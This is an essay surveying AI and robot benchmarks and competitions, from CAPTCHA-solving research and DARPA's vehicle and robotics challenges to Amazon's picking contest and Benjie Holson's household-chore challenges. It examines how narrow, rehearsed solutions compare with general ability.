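In 2014, Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which asks some visitors to pick out the squares of a photograph that contain, say, a traffic light. Researchers had already beaten the common image tests in 2010, according to *Dazed & Confused* (2023). *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) called the system "essentially broken". In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved 100% of its image puzzles, while earlier work had solved 68 to 71%. They used YOLO, a family of models for finding objects in images. These models are useful well beyond CAPTCHAs, but each version recognizes only the categories its developers trained it on.

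Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of puzzles people and bots had to solve to pass reCAPTCHAv2. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human, so a visitor's record may have mattered more than their answers.

General models can now attempt CAPTCHAs without special training, with uneven results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 18 kinds of puzzle in *COGNITION*, and the models solved 42.3% on the first try. The strongest model, GPT-5, cost less than ten cents per success on the easier kinds and ten to a hundred times as much on the six hardest. Human services charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, so they were a cheaper way to solve the hard ones. In one puzzle, GPT-5 correctly described how to trace a car's route to its end but then chose a point more than 700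 pixels away.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle in *HLL*. Four agents read every distorted word correctly, so the original type of CAPTCHA no longer separates people from general models. The researchers also made harder versions of five puzzle types, and versions of eight types in which an answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. The three best agents on the standard puzzles scored as follows.

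| Agent | Standard puzzles | Harder puzzles | Clicks and drags checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

Later models have done both better and worse than these averages. GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a web game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, including drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). In the same month, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) quoted an account of a Claude model that Anthropic restricts access to because it is so capable. The model spent so long trying to pick the odd shape out of a set that the test expired.

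Failing a CAPTCHA is weak evidence against general ability, because designers look for whatever people find easy and current machines find hard, which may be only a small part of intelligence. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues redesigned an animal-picking puzzle to require exact positions and counting, the success rate of the best models fell from over 95% to zero, even though the models were no less general than before.

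Narrow solvers are also still much cheaper to run. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, describes a script that found the correct answer in 0.006 seconds and an AI solver that lost 20 points by overruling it. Weaker models accepted the script's answer.

The newest systems combine the two routes. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a study that paired a general vision model with a specialized detector. The general model costs as much on the hundredth puzzle of a kind as on the first, while the detector answers in milliseconds but recognizes only the categories it was trained on. The general model handles unfamiliar puzzles, and its answers train the detector, which usually learns a new category after one or two encounters. Together they solved 85.4% of puzzles, more than either did alone. In a simulated year in which the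 site changed its images every month to defeat the detector, the system recovered every time.

This weakens the economics that Motoyama and colleagues described. In 2010, a site could make a $10,000 solver worthless by changing its puzzles. If a general model can retrain the solver for the price of a few answers, each change costs the attacker far less. A general model has made the narrow route cheaper here, as it did with the OSWorld script.

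### What AI gained

The designers' prediction held best among researchers. Von Ahn and colleagues credit Yahoo's test with prompting progress in reading distorted text, and Mori and Malik valued the endless supply of difficult images for testing their methods. A public, precisely stated problem helped people who already wanted a general solution.

The win-win argument held poorly among people who could make money by passing CAPTCHAs. They mostly hired workers to solve them, which did nothing to advance AI. The argument had considered only programs and overlooked that when a test is easy for people, they can be hired cheaply to pass it for someone else. Sites reduced the gain to AI further by changing their puzzles often. This made improving a solver unprofitable, which helped security but removed the incentive that was supposed to draw programmers into AI research.

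Much of the progress on CAPTCHAs also came from applying AI methods that already had other uses, such as shape matching, object detectors and general language models. Researchers' work specifically on CAPTCHAs is often narrow. *CaptchaMind* (2026), for example, introduces 16,000 computer-generated puzzles of eight kinds for training models to solve more such puzzles.

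## DARPA's robot competitions, 2004 to 2015

Spammers got past CAPTCHAs by hiring people to solve them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, banned similar help in its robot races by forbidding anyone to steer a vehicle once it left the starting line. It was harder to stop teams from preparing for a particular course. A team that knew the course could plan for every bend, and its vehicle might be useless on any other road. Between 2004 and 2015, DARPA tried to make this kind of preparation less worthwhile by keeping routes secret, adding traffic, giving every team the same robot and finally requiring one machine to do eight different jobs.

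### A route on a CD

The Grand Challenge of March 2004 offered $1 million for the fastest drive across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert within ten hours. About three hours before the start, each team received a CD with 2,586 waypoints, which are map coordinates to pass through in order. The CD also gave a speed limit and the width of the permitted corridor for each waypoint.

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had been preparing for months. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team first tried to make a "perfect map" of everywhere the race might go, about 50,000 square miles. They collected 650 gigabytes of data, drove many of the possible routes to record their exact positions, and spent about 1,000 hours correcting road maps by hand. The map still wasn't good enough to trust, so they decided to perfect only the route. On race morning,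 a program drew a path through the corridor, and 14 people at networked computers each corrected a section.

Secrecy made the narrow approach laborious while the team was mapping a whole region. It added much less work once the CD arrived, because the remaining work was easy to divide and a deadline doesn't limit how many people a team can use. Fourteen people could do 42 hours of work in three hours, and each had only about ten miles to check.

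No vehicle came close to finishing. The Red Team's robot, Sandstorm, went farthest, at 7.4 miles, and the path its team had prepared in advance contributed to its failures. At one point this path ran about a metre left of the centre of the road, and the software could adjust it only within a band that narrowed to one metre. The sensors detected the road, but the robot stayed within the band and hit a boulder. Later, a sharp angle in the prepared path caused the software to discard its laser readings at a hairpin bend. Sandstorm followed GPS alone, cut the corner and got stuck.

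Team Overbot, a rival team, concluded in its *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) that manual planning had not helped much and that stored terrain data had little value, because DARPA's waypoints already followed the roads closely. The paper also reported that Team DAD, another of the better teams, had privately admitted that its vehicle was just following the line between waypoints as precisely as it could. Although DARPA had kept the route secret for months, the waypoints it then released gave teams a fairly detailed solution to part of the problem.

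### Eleven minutes in the desert

For the second race, in October 2005, DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million. It barred teams from the area around the route ten weeks before the race and released the waypoints two hours before the start. According to DARPA's report to Congress (2006), 195 teams applied, 23 raced and five completed the 132 miles. Stanford's robot, Stanley, won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes. Carnegie Mellon took second and third place with Sandstorm and a newer vehicle, H1ghlander.

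Carnegie Mellon had again put a lot of labour into the route. In *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) describe how the team worked out detailed paths and speeds in advance for both robots, and write that robots could not yet manage without this planning. The team had more than 100 people, according to PBS's *Red Team*, while Stanford's had about 50.

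Stanford relied more on training its vehicle to recognise drivable ground. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that the team treated the race as a software problem because DARPA had announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the course. Stanley's lasers measured the ground up to 25 metres ahead, which was too short a distance for safe driving at high speed, so the team used a camera to extend the range. The software recorded the colour of ground that the lasers had just found to be drivable, searched for similar ground farther away, and kept updating its model of what a road looked like. If the camera showed a clear road, Stanley could go faster than 25 mph.

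This learning took months of test driving. In December 2004, Stanley drove about one mile on average between failures serious enough for a human driver to take over. By July 2005, it averaged 20 miles, and it completed its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without such a failure. By the time of that event, it had driven more than 1,200 miles by itself.

Stanley beat Sandstorm by about 11 minutes, less than 3% of the winning time. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera module Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm. Learned perception may therefore have decided who won the $2 million. But one race with such a small margin can't show that learning was the better approach in general, especially as H1ghlander lost engine power during the race, a fault unrelated to maps or perception. Teams using each approach finished, and neither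 of Carnegie Mellon's robots was far behind Stanley.

Stanley also depended on DARPA's file. It listed 2,935 waypoints, one about every 72 metres on average, so no robot had to find its own way across the desert. On 68% of the course, Stanley's speed was set by limits it could calculate in advance, either DARPA's own or those based on the sharpness of the turns. But the file wasn't enough to finish the course. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, DARPA's corridor matched the road poorly. Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the corridor's centre, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the centre would have been fatal in many places.

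Finishing the 2005 Grand Challenge showed that a vehicle could follow a desert road chosen by someone else at speed and avoid fixed obstacles. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) describes the result similarly and adds that robots still did poorly in rough country with widely spaced waypoints. Stanley, the winning vehicle, could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

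The prize was a poor guide to what teams would spend. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event in addition to the prize, and companies such as Volkswagen and Intel gave Stanford money, staff and equipment. Team Overbot pointed out that for groups with government research contracts, entering was in effect a sales expense that paid off even if they lost. For such a group, even a narrow solution that cost more than the $2 million prize could have been worth building.

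### Traffic on a mapped street

In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, vehicles had to merge, pass, park and take their turn at intersections on the streets of a closed air force base in California. They shared the roads with one another and with human drivers. Each had to cover about 60 miles in six hours, and DARPA added time penalties for dangerous or incorrect driving. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million, Stanford's Junior won $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin won $500,000, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Boss took just over four hours, and six vehicles finished, according to DARPA.

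Teams received a digital map of the streets a day before the race, which let them prepare for every lane and intersection but not for the other vehicles. Suppose there are 20 four-way intersections, and at each one a car may or may not be waiting on each of the other three roads. That makes 8 situations per intersection and 160 in total, and differences in arrival order and speed add many more. Writing a script for each would be impractical, but a rule that the first car to stop goes first covers a large share of them, as it does for human drivers.

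Traffic in the 2007 Urban Challenge made writing general driving rules less work than rehearsing the course, which was an improvement on the 2005 race. But the rules still covered only one kind of task. DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights, so teams could leave them out of their software, and it supplied a map, so vehicles didn't have to work out the street layout. Finishing the race showed that a vehicle could drive in light traffic on streets mapped in advance.

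### The same robot for everyone

In the races, a team with more money could buy better sensors and more preparation. DARPA tried to remove both advantages in Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), a research programme that began in 2004. It gave each of eight teams two identical robots, about the size of a supermarket trolley, with stereo cameras and GPS but no long-range lasers. Scientific American's *No Directions Required* reports that each team also received $2 million to $3 million to write software that could learn to navigate cross-country.

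According to Jackel and colleagues, who helped run the programme, teams sent their code about once a month to a government group, which loaded it onto its own copy of the robot and ran it on a course about 100 metres long. The group changed the course every month so that teams could not memorize it. Teams got the complete logs afterwards, but by then the course was out of date. This is close to a private test set, an idea researchers later used for puzzles.

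When the course changes between tests, a faster run may only mean an easier course. DARPA therefore ran a standard program, the best available in 2004, on every course and divided each team's speed by the standard program's. If the standard program averages half a metre per second and a team's averages one, the team scores 2, however hard the course is. To enter the programme's second phase, a team had to be at least 10% faster than the standard program on two of three final tests. All eight teams qualified, with speeds from 1.2 to 2.2 times the standard program's. By the end of the programme, the best systems reached about 2.5 times its speed.

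Since the robots were the same, these gains had to come from software, and since the courses were new, they are unlikely to have come from memorizing. They are better evidence of a transferable skill than Stanley's win, although Stanley's win was far more impressive. It is still somewhat uncertain how far the skill extended. About 70% of the tests took place at one army base in Virginia, so teams could have adapted to its vegetation without knowing any particular course. The task on every course was also to reach a given point.

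In the last test, DARPA placed the goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers. A robot with good long-range vision would see the dead end and go around it. Many teams' robots drove in, but they added the barriers to their maps, and after two runs they usually avoided the dead end. This was also memorization, but the robots did it during the test, without help from their developers.

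New courses cost the tester money. In a companion programme, small four-legged robots walked over manufactured boards that imitated rough ground. DARPA wanted a new board for each test because a team that already had the board could write a script for crossing it. The boards were too expensive to replace every time, so testers sometimes had to turn or tilt an old one to defeat the scripts. A test that relies on novelty needs someone to keep paying for new tasks, but the cost argument usually covers only what entrants pay.

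### Eight jobs for one body

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, tested robots' bodies as well as their software, whereas LAGR had given every team the same robot. It followed the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when radiation kept workers out of places where they might have limited the damage. At the finals in California in June 2015, 23 teams competed for a top prize of $2 million. Each robot had an hour to drive a utility vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, complete a surprise task, get through rubble and climb some stairs. Each task earned one point, and ties went to the faster team.

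DARPA's case for this design was a kind of cost argument about hardware. Factories and power stations have doors, stairs, valves and tools that suit the human body. An engineer can easily build one machine that turns valves and another that climbs stairs, but a rescue team can't bring a different machine for every possible problem. If one robot has to do all these jobs with human tools, the cheapest design should be a general-purpose body.

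Organizers of other robot contests had reached a similar conclusion after seeing how narrowly specialized entries won. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, complain that teams in one robot soccer league depended on special devices for kicking and holding the ball, which were easier to develop than good AI. In a 2005 rescue contest, teams could multiply their score by adding different kinds of sensor to detect the same victim. Their own contest, HuroCup, adds up one robot's scores in eight events, including a sprint, an obstacle run and weightlifting. A heavy arm motor helps with the weights but makes the robot top-heavy when it has to balance. Special equipment is therefore a handicap in every event where it isn't needed, even if the team got it for free.

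DARPA included the surprise task to guard against rehearsal. Teams knew that robots would have to handle something, but not what. On the first day of the finals, robots had to pull down a lever, and on the second they had to move a plug from one socket to another. DARPA published the other seven tasks well in advance, and teams could practise them on home-made copies of the course. Only one of the eight points depended on the surprise task, so a robot that failed it could still score seven.

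Unlike the vehicles in the races, these robots had human operators, who watched through the robots' sensors and sent commands. DARPA limited the operators' help by degrading communications. While a robot was indoors, the fast link that carried its images cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time, and only a connection of 9,600 bits per second stayed up throughout. An operator who steered every movement would lose a lot of time, while a robot that could complete a whole step on its own would keep working. This rewarded some autonomy, but people still identified the lever and decided what to do with it. As with the CAPTCHA-solving services, a person supplied part of the general ability, and the score didn't measure how much.

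After a simulated contest in 2013, DARPA also lent the teams that had done well a standard robot, Boston Dynamics' two-legged humanoid Atlas, so that software groups could compete without building their own. But teams could decline the loan, and others brought their own designs, so better hardware could again win the contest, unlike in LAGR.

### KAIST's wheels

Team KAIST, from a South Korean university, won the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge with DRC-HUBO, a humanoid robot the team had designed itself. It completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes 28 seconds. DRC-HUBO could walk upright or kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs. Rolling was faster on flat ground and much safer, because a kneeling robot is hard to tip over. Many of the walking robots fell, and a fall often delayed a team by several minutes or ended its run.

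Whether the wheels on KAIST's robot were a shortcut depends on what the contest was supposed to measure. If it was a test of walking on two legs, it gave KAIST credit for avoiding the skill. But DARPA had asked for robots that could work in places built for people, and it didn't require them to have two legs or look human. Wheels are useful on almost all of the flat floor in such places, including buildings that KAIST's engineers had never seen. So, unlike a recording of the answers to one test, they are useful beyond the contest.

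The other teams' results support this reading. A robot from the University of Bonn with a wheel at the end of each of its four legs completed seven tasks in only 34 minutes, but it didn't climb the stairs. KAIST's more complex robot could both roll and walk, which earned it the eighth point. Wheels weren't essential, since a team from the Florida institute IHMC completed all eight tasks with a borrowed Atlas that walked everywhere, taking about six minutes longer than KAIST. Another team scored six points with a robot of the same design as KAIST's, so the body didn't guarantee a win.

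DRC-HUBO was therefore a good general design for places with mostly flat ground. The course favoured it because most of the ground between tasks was flat, and teams knew that beforehand. A real accident might leave hoses, broken concrete and water on the floor, and the robot would then have to walk much more. The finals showed little about how well it would cope, since a robot could do most of the course on wheels.

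### What became of the machines

The driving contests led to a self-driving car industry, mainly through the people who took part. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon joined him. The project became Waymo, which now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Team DAD's spinning laser scanner, which DARPA said in 2006 was being marketed to military customers, became a common sensor on self-driving cars. In a retrospective ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) quotes its liaison to the Marine Corps, who credits the teams' fresh thinking with setting off major advances in robotic vehicles. DARPA has reasons to praise its own contest, but the entrants' later careers support the claim.

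Detailed maps, which had looked like the narrow approach in 2004, also proved useful later. Waymo maps a city closely before it offers rides there. The Red Team's 1,000 hours of corrections were used for a single race, whereas a city map is used for every trip on the same streets, so its cost per trip becomes small. Such preparation can therefore make sense for a business even when it would be wasteful for a contest. It is still specific to the places on the map, so a company has to pay for it again in each new city.

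Off-road driving without a prepared route took much longer. In 2021, DARPA began a programme called RACER to develop driving software for rough country, and by 2024 it was holding field tests about every six months, according to DARPA (2024). The finished software can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, and DARPA states that it needs neither GPS nor pre-mapped routes, whereas Stanley had relied on GPS and almost 3,000 waypoints. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that the agency presented these results as fulfilling the original promise of the Grand Challenge. That was more than 20 years after the first race, which suggests that much of the general problem was still unsolved when five vehicles finished the course in 2005.

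The disaster robots have had less effect on disaster response. In 2024, Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas that teams had borrowed and replaced it with an electric model meant for factory work. Companies developing humanoids now mostly aim at factories, warehouses and homes. At Fukushima, engineers retrieved the first sample of melted fuel in November 2024 using a telescopic rod with a gripper, which they had designed for that one job. Engineers who know the task and have years to prepare can still do better with a narrow tool. DARPA's argument for general-purpose bodies applies to the first hours of an accident, when nobody knows what the robot will have to do.

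Placings in one race were a fairly good guide to which teams would do well in the next. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon took the top two places in both 2005 and 2007, in opposite orders. The placings were much less informative about the machines. Both teams built new vehicles for 2007, and Virginia Tech, whose two robots had stopped after 44 and 39 miles in the 2005 desert race, came third in the 2007 city race.

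## Warehouse picking and household chores

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in an interview that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes how a participant at a later workshop on measuring progress towards general AI turned this into a test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home, whose householder has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's builders. The robot has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

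The test uses an unfamiliar kitchen to rule out machines that can only make coffee. The test's author accepts that a builder might store a database of every coffee maker on the market, but argues that programming the hand movements for each one would be prohibitive because kitchens and coffee containers vary so much. Suppose there are 500 coffee makers, 20 kinds of container and 50 kitchen layouts. Writing a separate routine for every combination would require 500,000 routines. But if routines can be reused, so that the one for opening a tin works in every kitchen, 570 are enough. The work needed to build a coffee-only machine therefore depends on how much the parts of the job affect one another, which can't be determined by counting different kitchens.

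The author also argues explicitly from cost. Hand-coding most of the skills would be possible, but it would be "much cheaper simply to build a coffeemaker into the robot", so the author concludes that the only economical approach is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. This doesn't follow, because if a built-in machine is the cheapest source of coffee, the cheapest solution is narrow, and only the requirement to use the householder's equipment rules it out. The author needs to compare the costs of hand-coding and general learning, but doesn't. The argument works better as a point about motives. Nobody who just wanted coffee would pay to hand-code all those movements, so anyone who builds a robot that can use a stranger's kitchen probably wants it for other chores too. A large prize for passing the test would weaken that inference.

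A robot arm at the University of Edinburgh can do part of the test. According to the university's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*, it follows verbal instructions, looks for a mug in drawers with unfamiliar opening mechanisms, and mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle. It can adapt if someone moves the mug. The full test would also require it to get through the front door, talk to a stranger and find the kitchen.

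### New products 45 minutes before the run

Amazon ran a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots had to find particular products in a cluttered container and move them to another, as its warehouse workers do. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of the 26 teams in the first contest. In the early contests, Amazon supplied a standard shelf and teams knew every product in advance, so they could practise with each one for as long as they liked.

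In 2017 Amazon revealed the products for each run only 45 minutes before it started, as Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) explain in *Cartman*. Half came from a list of 40 that the teams already had, and half were new. The picking task used 32 products, so 16 were new. A team could still prepare for each new product individually, but it had less than three minutes for each on average.

The winning robot, Cartman, came from a team at the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision that had built a procedure for learning new products quickly. The team had already trained an image-recognition network on about 200 pictures of the 40 known products in cluttered piles. When the new products arrived, team members photographed them two at a time under the robot's camera, each in seven positions. Software separated each product from the background to produce labelled training pictures, and people corrected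 its mistakes. This took about seven minutes. The network then trained on the old and new pictures together until shortly before the run. NimbRo, which came second, used a similar method. Amazon's rule made a fast way of learning any product more valuable than a detailed file on each one.

Cartman's body was much more specialized. Most teams used jointed arms, which suit many jobs but need complicated planning to move in a straight line without hitting a shelf. Cartman slid along three straight rails, like a gantry crane, and had a wrist with a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper. It planned a movement in 0.02 seconds on average. But the rails have to span the whole workspace, so this design would not work for fetching coffee.

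Amazon also changed the rules in 2017 to let teams build their own storage, which suited Cartman's design. Cartman's team chose two open boxes that the robot could reach into from above. They made the boxes about the same size and colour as Amazon's red containers, so one vision system worked for both. The 2017 changes therefore made it easier to tailor the workspace to the robot, although they also made it harder to prepare for particular products.

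*Mechanical Design of a Cartesian Manipulator for Warehouse Pick and Place* (McTaggart, Smith and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of producing Cartman at under A$10,000. Gizmodo Australia (2017) called it the cheapest build in the contest. According to New Atlas, the team also put in over 15,000 hours. At an assumed A$40 an hour, that labour would have cost over A$600,000, more than sixty times as much as the hardware. First prize was US$80,000.

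In the final, Cartman scored 272 points to NimbRo's 235. Three other finalists had a higher success rate at gripping, but Cartman was better at noticing and correcting errors. It weighed each product to check that it had the right one, for example, and moved unwanted products aside to find one underneath. In a day-long test that included four products from outside Amazon's set, it succeeded on 72% of 863 attempts. It made about 120 picks an hour, while a person can make about 400. Because nobody could have rehearsed half the products, the win is good evidence that Cartman could recognize and grip unfamiliar things in a box, but it is no evidence of ability at any other kind of task.

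Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that warehouse picking robots now handle thousands of types of object reliably, because the task is simple and a company can design the surroundings around the robot. Roboticists they interviewed put reliability in such deployments above 99%.

### A rule against orange peelers

Homes are much harder to arrange around a robot. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought a recent robot competition had focused too much on fighting and too little on chores, set fifteen household challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Robots had recently become good at folding laundry through learning from demonstration, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Holson warned that success with towels didn't mean the method would work for everything,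 because folding needs little force or finger control, no sense of touch, and accuracy of only one to three centimetres. He chose tasks he expected to need more.

| Type of task | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a push door with a round knob | Go through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
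| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson expected a robot to get through the round-knob door by December and thought the dress shirt task was three to ten years away. He later told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had meant some bronze tasks to last a month or two, silver and gold another six months, and the hardest a year or a year and a half.

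Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot working by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. It also had to be a general-purpose manipulator, a robot whose arms can handle many kinds of object. Wheels were allowed, but "industrial automation orange peelers don't count". Holson reserved the right to be arbitrary about entries he thought broke the spirit of the challenge.

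Holson's contest relied on an eligibility rule and a judge to require generality, because cost would not have kept the orange peelers out. It gave a separate medal to the first robot to do each task, whereas DARPA's finals required one robot to do all eight jobs. An entrant could therefore try for a single medal, and one task is far below any plausible break-even number.

The rule restricts the robot's body more than its software. Holson says he once programmed a general-purpose robot to go through a self-closing pull door. He disqualified this attempt because it took more than four minutes and he had no public video, and adds that it needed a special doorstop. He doesn't object to the hand-written program, so a general-purpose robot with a different program for each task could apparently have won all fifteen medals.

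The organizers of a humanoid contest at Ancient Olympia, also in September 2025, avoided the problem by leaving out the high jump. One of them, Patrick Jarvis, explains in Gulf Today's *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025) that "you'd have to build special legs", which most humanoids don't need. Dropping an event is simpler than deciding which robots are eligible, but it works only for events that nobody will miss. Holson couldn't have left out laundry just because a purpose-built folding machine might win, since laundry is one of the main things people want a robot to do.

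### Nine hours of data per task

The round-knob door task went unsolved until October, when a robot from IHMC, the Florida institute that had also done well in DARPA's finals, got through one in 18 seconds. On 22 December the start-up Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), with videos of its robots doing eleven of the fifteen tasks, including three of the five golds (the pull door, the key and the greasy pan). The company doesn't count one of the eleven, peeling an orange, because the robot used a metal tool and tools were against the rules. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of the dress shirt.

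All the robots used versions of one general model, based on the company's π0.6, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. For each task, the company collected demonstrations and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on them. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data, and the sock took about eight. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task.

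The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had been trained on pictures and text but had none of π0.6's robot training. It completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress on average. So most of what the robots could do after fine-tuning depended on the earlier robot training.

In the cost model, this is a general system with a high development cost and a small extra cost for each task. Both can be measured in hours of robot data. π0, an earlier base model from the company, used 10,000 hours of data from 68 tasks, according to New Atlas. If π0.6 needed about the same, ten tasks at nine hours each would add 90 hours, or less than 1%.

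The cost of building a specialist from scratch for each task is unknown. If each specialist needed 1,000 hours of data, the general route would need less data in total from the 11th task onward. If each needed only 100 hours, that point would come at the 110th task. The comparison with the standard model doesn't show which figure is closer, because that model had only a few hours of data per task and failed at every task. It suggests that a learning system of that kind would need more than nine hours per task, but it doesn't show what an engineer would have to spend on a machine that only peels oranges.

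Physical Intelligence, though, had already paid for its base model, which it built to sell to people with many other uses for robots, so the challenge cost it only the fine-tuning. Counted that way, the general route was cheaper from the first task. The company hopes to give other firms the same advantage. Physical Intelligence (2026) points out that robot developers still have to build almost everything for each application, whereas app developers can use an existing language model.

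A medal is also weaker evidence than a success rate, because one good video is enough to win it. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. Holson's rules didn't require Physical Intelligence to publish its average success rate, but it did, so readers can see how reliable its robots were.

### General ability or ten separate skills

These results could come from a general ability that is easy to specialize, or from narrow skills that happen to share a starting point. Physical Intelligence argues for a general ability, on the grounds that someone else chose the tasks and that they require a variety of skills. Holson's reaction gives this some support. He had expected spreading peanut butter to need force sensors and turning socks inside out to need a hand with many fingers. In a comment in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics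 then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits that he was wrong and that cameras and pincer grippers were enough.

Rivière and Denain also cite evidence from outside the company, an experiment by the Toyota Research Institute that compared a fine-tuned general model with specialists that had each trained on a single task. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the general model did at least as well as the specialists on nearly all the tasks. A specialist that learns from data therefore seems to have little advantage left, even on its own task.

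But Rivière and Denain are sceptical about the key demonstration. Physical Intelligence showed the robot using a key in a lockbox and a door, with no evidence that it could open other locks. In the videos, the robot turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those locks. They argue that a robot with one such skill is worth little, since a purpose-built machine does a single fixed task better.

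Holson similarly told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, nine hours of data becomes 90 after one step and 900 after two. Ten tasks at 900 hours each would need 9,000 hours, nearly as much as π0's entire base dataset. The low data requirement that Physical Intelligence reports is for doing each task in roughly the conditions in which it was demonstrated.

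The evidence for general ability differs from skill to skill. Rivière and Denain report that π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home, and that an earlier model, with training data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in homes it had never seen. "A set of narrow skills" understates what the models can do in those chores, but nobody has yet shown more than a narrow skill with the key. The base model is general in a valuable sense, because it can learn many tasks with little effort, but its developers knew what the tasks were and collected data for each one. The ten successes therefore fall short of Chollet's developer-aware generalization. The coffee test is stricter because developers can't record nine hours of demonstrations in the householder's kitchen.

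Customers may not need that much generality. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot running π0.6 worked by itself 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's, and that π0.6 also packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Another firm, DYNA Robotics, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, according to Rivière and Denain. In both cases, a business uses a general model as a cheap way to get a specialized robot.

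### Faster oranges and harder chores

In April 2026 the Chinese company Robotera (星动纪元) took first place in three of Holson's original tasks, as GMT8 Press reported in *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Its robot peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's had used a tool and taken 2 minutes 46 seconds. Robotera's robot also unlocked a door in 49 seconds, compared with 66, and learned to turn a sock inside out from 120 examples, compared with 176, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*.

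Holson's rules may have encouraged this choice of target. Once someone has done a task, he accepts a new winner only if it is at least 25% faster, and Robotera's time with the key was about 26% shorter. A company can therefore earn a medal by making one skill faster, but not by building a robot that opens twenty different locks at the old speed.

By then Holson had set a second round of fifteen tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, because robots had done nearly all of the first about a year and three months sooner than he expected. Several of the new tasks need speed, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others are long, such as frying an egg and plating it, or taking a rubbish bag out through a door and a gate and wheeling the bin to the kerb. The rest are:

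- separating an egg yolk using the shell
- cleaning up a large ketchup spill
- making a bed, fitting a sheet and putting on a duvet cover
- opening a granola bar, finding page 67 in a paperback and sorting a hand of cards
- carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt

Holson added the ketchup because readers complained that robots in the first round had waved a sponge about without cleaning much. He also asked for a stricter version of the key task, in which the robot has to use the key with the hand it lands in, without help from the other. He kept the requirement for general-purpose manipulators but dropped the one for normal-speed video, because robot companies wouldn't stop speeding theirs up. The second round seems to have had no winner so far.

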